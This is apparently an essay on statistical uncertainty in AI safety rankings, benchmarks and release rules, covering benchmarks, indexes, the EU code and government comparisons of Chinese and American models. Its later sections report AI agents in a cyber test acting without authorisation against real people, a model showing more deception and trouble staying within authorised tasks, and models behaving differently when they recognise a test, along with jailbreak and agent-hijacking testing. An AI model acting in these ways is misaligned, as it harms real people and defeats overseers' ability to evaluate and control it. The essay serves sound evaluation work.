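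With 12,000 prompts, chance affects a system's grade mainly near the limits between grades. If the reference rate is 2%, the limit between Good and Fair is 3%, and the measured rate for a system with a true rate of 3% has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Systems that score between about 2.7% and 3.3% could belong in either grade. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the prompts are divided evenly among the hazards, each has 1,000, and the uncertain range widens to 1.9% to 4.1%.

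Mistakes by the AI judges matter most for the top grade, Excellent, which has a limit of 12 violating responses in 12,000. If the judges wrongly flag one safe response in 1,000, a system that gave only safe responses would get about 12 flags and miss the top grade roughly half the time. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, whose notes describe version 0.5, warns of "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, the judges' errors and differences between a system's answers to the same prompt. It adds that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. It withholds the names of the tested systems while the method is in development.

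The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ranks models on its dashboard by a Risk Index. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover help with dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in two sets of text-based games. When the dashboard launched, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.6 and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

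| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | AILuminate 1.0 | Risk Index at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 4.3, and letters | Five grades | 0 to 100, lower is safer |
| Sample | 7 reviewers, 37 indicators | 12,000 private prompts per language | 6 tests, sizes not given in the announcement |
| Error estimate | None in the report | A general warning in the version 0.5 notes | None in the announcement |
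| Ties | Shared letters, but places follow scores to two decimals | Systems with the same grade are tied | Order follows the average, with no stated rule for ties |

Equal weights make the Risk Index simple, but they give overconfidence on exam questions the same importance as help with dangerous biology. An average can also count the same trait twice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If four of six tests mostly measure strictness, a model that refuses readily will rank well even if it is often untruthful.

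Near-ties are common on such lists. On a 17-model index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, four models whose scores round to 71 rank 9th to 12th. The index's letter grades separate the models too little, since every model from 2nd to 16th gets a B. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes a profile of each model. In its November 2026 results for a test of chemical weapons safeguards, for example, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

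Errors can also pass from one scoreboard to another. The Future of Life Institute uses Arena's leaderboard to help choose which companies to grade, and gives its reviewers results from the Center for AI Safety and from Stanford's HELM benchmarks. Its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) shows scores without margins of error. On one part, SimpleSafetyTests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98, a gap of about two answers, since the test has only 100 items according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*. The table has no results for the Z.ai and Alibaba models under review, but the reviewers still had to grade both companies on current harms.

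### How company report cards differ from hospital tables

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, far fewer than the number of hospitals in a hospital table. Shrinkage and corrections for over-dispersion depend on how much the units truly differ, which is hard to estimate from only nine. Even if every score were exact, the standard error of the estimated variance between companies would be about half the variance itself. The companies also seem to form separate groups, so their overall average may be a poor estimate for any one of them. However, a regulator can read the full evidence on nine companies, which nobody could do for thousands of schools.

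There is no formula for the chance error in a reviewer's opinion of a safety framework, as there is for a death rate, so the error has to be estimated by comparing reviewers. Collecting more documents won't necessarily make the reviewers agree. Recruiting more reviewers would reduce the standard error, but halving it from 0.19 would take 28 reviewers.

AI companies also decide much of what outsiders see, whereas hospitals can't improve their death rates by declining to report deaths. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive company may get the same F as a careless one. The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and publishing a whistleblowing policy is easier than protecting whistleblowers. Reviewers did look for differences between policy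 and practice, and marked Meta down because its record didn't match its policy.

Rewarding disclosure is still reasonable, since outsiders can't check what a company hides. The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure", and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He also said that more than half the companies had answered it, compared with little or no interest at first. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, which is a slightly smaller share now that there are nine companies. Separate scores for disclosure and conduct would show readers which of the two had changed.

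Goldstein complained that some school must always come last. Similarly, one AI company must come first even if none is good enough. Anthropic leads with a C+, and the best grade any company got for existential safety was a D+. Krishan called Anthropic the "safest" AI company in his headline, in quotation marks, before explaining that its grade was a C+. The institute asks reviewers to mark against absolute standards, so the C+ means they found even the leader's safety practices mediocre, which its rank alone would not show.

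## Comparisons in release decisions and in regulation

A company or regulator usually needs to know whether a model's risk is below some limit, and it can't learn this from other models' results. Anthropic's lead on the AI Safety Index, for example, doesn't show that any of its models is safe enough to release, because all the ranked companies' models could exceed the limit.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes this a rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first defines measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which it would accept. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

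OpenAI's recent decisions followed the same logic. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI classed as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026. The threshold describes what a model could do on its own against well-protected systems, not how it compares with rivals. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It had also held back some large training runs for future versions while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them.

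Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The word "more" implies a comparison, but Jain's stated reason was that the model had not met the company's standards. It could have done better than every rival on the tests and still fallen short of them. Its failure also does not show that it was less safe than models already on sale, since a company with a lower standard might have released it.

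Comparisons enter these decisions anyway, for two good reasons. First, nobody can calculate an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way hospital statisticians calculate a death rate, but it is easier to judge whether a new model is riskier than one already in use. Second, if a company holds a model back, people keep using the old one, so the alternative to release is rarely zero risk.

### No failures in 300 tests

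Severe failures are rare, which makes both the limit and the comparison hard to check. If a model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent,

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Passing all 300 therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n.

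| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 tests | In 3,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | almost 0 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | almost 0 | 10,000 |

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If 300 tests consist of 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, they count as only 30 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5%.

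The usual standard error formula is uninformative when a model passes every test, because it always gives zero. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists one of the comparison models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 maths problems. A model that would fail 9% of such problems still has about a 6% chance of getting all 30 right.

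Suppose a new model fails none of 300 safety tests and the previous model failed 2 of them. This result would not justify announcing that the failures have been eliminated, because when two equally safe models produce two failures between them, both failures come from the same model about half the time. If the new model has no failures, the previous model must have at least 6 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test.

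A score of zero is more informative when the comparison model's count is large. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, another Chinese model, attempted 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws and never reached the most severe outcome. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. But 0 in 41 is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 is incapable of reaching that outcome.

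In the same report, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most capable models succeeded in 6 and 7. The difference between 1 and 6 successes is just short of statistical significance, with a p-value of 5.7%. Kimi K3's average progress, 17 of the 32 steps against 28.5, is better evidence that it was weaker. But UK AISI and CAISI also wanted to know whether Kimi K3 could complete such an attack at all, and one success was enough to show that it could, at least on a network with no active defenders.

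### Which mistake costs more

A company can release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Let q be the probability that the model is unsafe, H the cost of releasing an unsafe model, and D the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice only if

q × H < (1 − q) × D, which means q < D / (D + H)

If releasing an unsafe model is as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release the model when it is more likely safe than not. If releasing an unsafe model is 99 times as bad, the company should release it only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1%.

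An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the new model is presumed to be no worse unless there is strong evidence that it is worse. Suppose the failure rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and each model is tested 300 times. The difference will be significant only about 6% of the time, so a company that releases the model unless it finds a significant increase will almost always miss the rise. England's hospital regulator could set very wide funnel limits because false alarms were its main worry, but when the harm is severe, the developer should have to show that the risk is low enough.

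This caution can delay the release of a model that rarely fails. A rule that allows no failures in 300 tests would hold back a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. The delay may be short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the date it had planned for its predecessor. But if a new model's true failure rate is half that of the one people are using, every month of delay causes failures that the company could have prevented. Comparing the new model with the current one therefore helps to estimate D, but it can't by itself show that q is small.

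### New models and their predecessors

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and often comparing it with earlier models. In a summary of its safety work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It cites offline tests and jailbreak attempts by people inside and outside the company. The statement does not include the size of the difference or an uncertainty interval.

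"Significantly" can mean that a gap is large or that it is unlikely to be due to chance. If testers make 50 jailbreak attempts on each of two models, a drop in the success rate from 10% on one to 4% on the other would be large but could easily be due to chance.

Small gaps lead to a different mistake, which is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that the new model is as safe as the old one. To support that conclusion, a company has to choose the largest increase in failures it would tolerate and then show that

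(new failure rate − old failure rate) + 1.64 × standard error of the gap < tolerated increase

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 2% of a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The standard error of the gap is 0.63 percentage points, so the upper limit on the increase in failure rate is about 1 point. Despite the identical scores, the new model could still fail nearly 50% more often than the old one. Ruling out an increase of 0.2 points would take about 26,500 prompts for each model. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce that number, as it did in the 500-task example.

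Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters for the comparison with older models because a model whose training drew on a test has an advantage on that test that it may not have elsewhere.

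### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the EU code, a developer can skip some of the code's requirements if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer judges this separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The code presumes that developers know enough about their own models.

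The new model then has to meet all of these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
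- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

Lower scores count as safer here because the benchmarks measure what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own. In its text, the European Commission gives no number for "negligible", but it tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

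Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on that missing number. If two models are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores higher on none of them is 1 in 1,024, so without some margin almost no equally capable model would qualify. But a developer might call any increase negligible if it isn't statistically significant, which would make it easier to qualify with shorter benchmarks. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, with the rate of disagreement from the 500-task example, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points, so an increase of 6 points would pass.

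A safety margin should have the opposite effect, and one can be calculated by using capability scores instead of failure rates in the formula for comparing failure rates. Suppose the developer tolerates an increase of 2 points. With 500 tasks and a standard error of 1.6 points, the new model would have to score at least 0.6 points below the reference. With 2,000 tasks, it could score up to 0.7 points above. A developer seeking the exemption would then have a reason to test more.

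Small increases could also add up. If each model could be a point more capable than the last, the tenth successor would be 10 points more capable than the original. The code seems to guard against this, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment wouldn't normally qualify as a reference for the next. The protection is weaker for models that were on sale before July 2025. They can serve as references without a full assessment, so a new model may inherit a level of risk that nobody has formally accepted.

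A developer with the status no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

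Signing the code is voluntary, and the safety chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Its drafters assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies. Enforcement for new models began in principle on 2 August 2025 but was to be gradual, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in 2027.

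### American comparisons with Chinese models

The US centre has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models, and it usually reports uncertainty, but not always for the result that people quote. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks include assessing American and adversary systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A tester with a stake in the outcome can still be right, but it has more reason to fix its methods in advance and publish its margins of error.

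CAISI uses the Bradley-Terry formula to combine results from many benchmarks, treating each task as an opponent and the task's difficulty as the opponent's rating. A 400-point increase in a model's rating multiplies its odds of passing a task by ten, just as it multiplies the odds of winning a matchup on Arena.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 ± 28 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 1,260 ± 28, with 95% intervals. The 460-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance. V4's 51-point lead over the small American model GPT-5.4 mini (749 ± 46) is less certain. If the errors are independent, the interval for that lead runs from about −3 to 105. CAISI reasonably called the two scores similar. It gave no margins of error for the percentages on individual benchmarks.

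The main finding, that V4 was "about 8 months" behind, had no interval either. A gap of 460 points over 8 months implies that the American frontier rises by about 58 points a month, so V4's margin of error of 28 points amounts to only about half a month. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's estimate is more credible, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that were not public. But CAISI captioned one of its charts as showing the benchmarks on which V4 lags, so the overall score is a fairer summary than that chart.

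The July report on GLM-5.2 gives a margin for nearly every benchmark score. The error bars show one standard error on the benchmark charts but 95% intervals on the overall chart, and a reader who skips the captions could easily confuse them. The report also bolds the top score on each benchmark, even when the lead is tiny. For example, on a set of 55 maths problems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 97.7 ± 1.0 to 97.3 ± 1.1.

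Some of the margins are too narrow for conclusions beyond the tasks tested. The benchmark of software flaws on which Kimi K3 scored zero for the most severe outcome has 41 tasks, each scored on 16 points. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Under the usual formula, a standard error that small requires about 2,000 independent results, which would fit three runs of all 656 points. But the points on one task are far from independent, because they mark stages of the same attempt. If GLM-5.2's scores on the 41 tasks had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, treating each task as one result would give a standard error of 3.1. In the joint report on Kimi K3, published two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark, almost three of the original standard errors higher. Different test conditions may explain the change.

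Those conditions can change scores by more than the gaps between models. CAISI ran the maths tests with a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On each of those tests, the five models in its table scored within 5 points of one another.

The safeguard results are less certain than the capability scores, and CAISI mentions no error bars in the captions of those charts. In one test, CAISI gives each model 30 harmful requests, then repeats them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. Choosing the best of 30 tends to overstate how well it works, an effect known as the winner's curse. If every jailbreak made a model comply with 5% of requests, and the results were independent, the best would appear to succeed about 14% of the time. CAISI avoids this problem in its tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by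 picking the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. It doesn't mention a second set in its description of the jailbreak test.

A single figure for China's lag also hides differences between skills. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar to an American model from December in overall capabilities, but to one from February in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute reported a range, finding that on cyber tasks, recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The range reflects differences between models and isn't a confidence interval, but it shows better than a single figure how imprecise the estimate is.

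Such comparisons could matter under the EU code. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft to the code's standard if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the code sets no margin and gives no rule for cases where the ranking depends on which skill is tested. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but scored significantly lower on one of CAISI's software engineering tests. The exemption also covers more models as open models improve, whether or not the open models' risks are acceptable.

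### Models that recognise a test

Even a carefully calculated interval does not account for a model behaving differently because it recognises a test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff discovered in July 2026 that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted this way. When the investigators replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

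The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at spotting tests. Suppose that two models attack in 2% of the runs they recognise as tests and in 20% of the others. Then

observed attack rate = share recognised × 2% + share not recognised × 20%

If the older model recognises 20% of the runs as tests and the newer one recognises 70%, their observed rates are 16.4% and 7.4%. The newer model looks more than twice as safe, but the two would behave identically in real use if neither mistook it for a test. Running the test 10,000 times would narrow the newer model's interval to 6.9–7.9%, but its true rate in real use would still be 20%.

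That example assumes that recognising a test makes a model behave better, and the investigation gives some reason to doubt this. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce its attack rate. Perhaps its beliefs about the target had little effect on its behaviour, or perhaps it didn't believe what it was told. Testers could limit the comparison to runs in which the models don't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Records of real use would be better evidence, if monitoring is good enough to catch failures.

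METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reached a related conclusion three days earlier. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

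If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, comparing how often two models misbehave can give the wrong answer. In simplified form,

risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 long tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, which is one success per 100,000 tasks. Its successor makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 10% of them because it is more capable, which is one success per 20,000 tasks. A ranking by number of attempts would rate the successor as safer, although it would cause five times as much harm.
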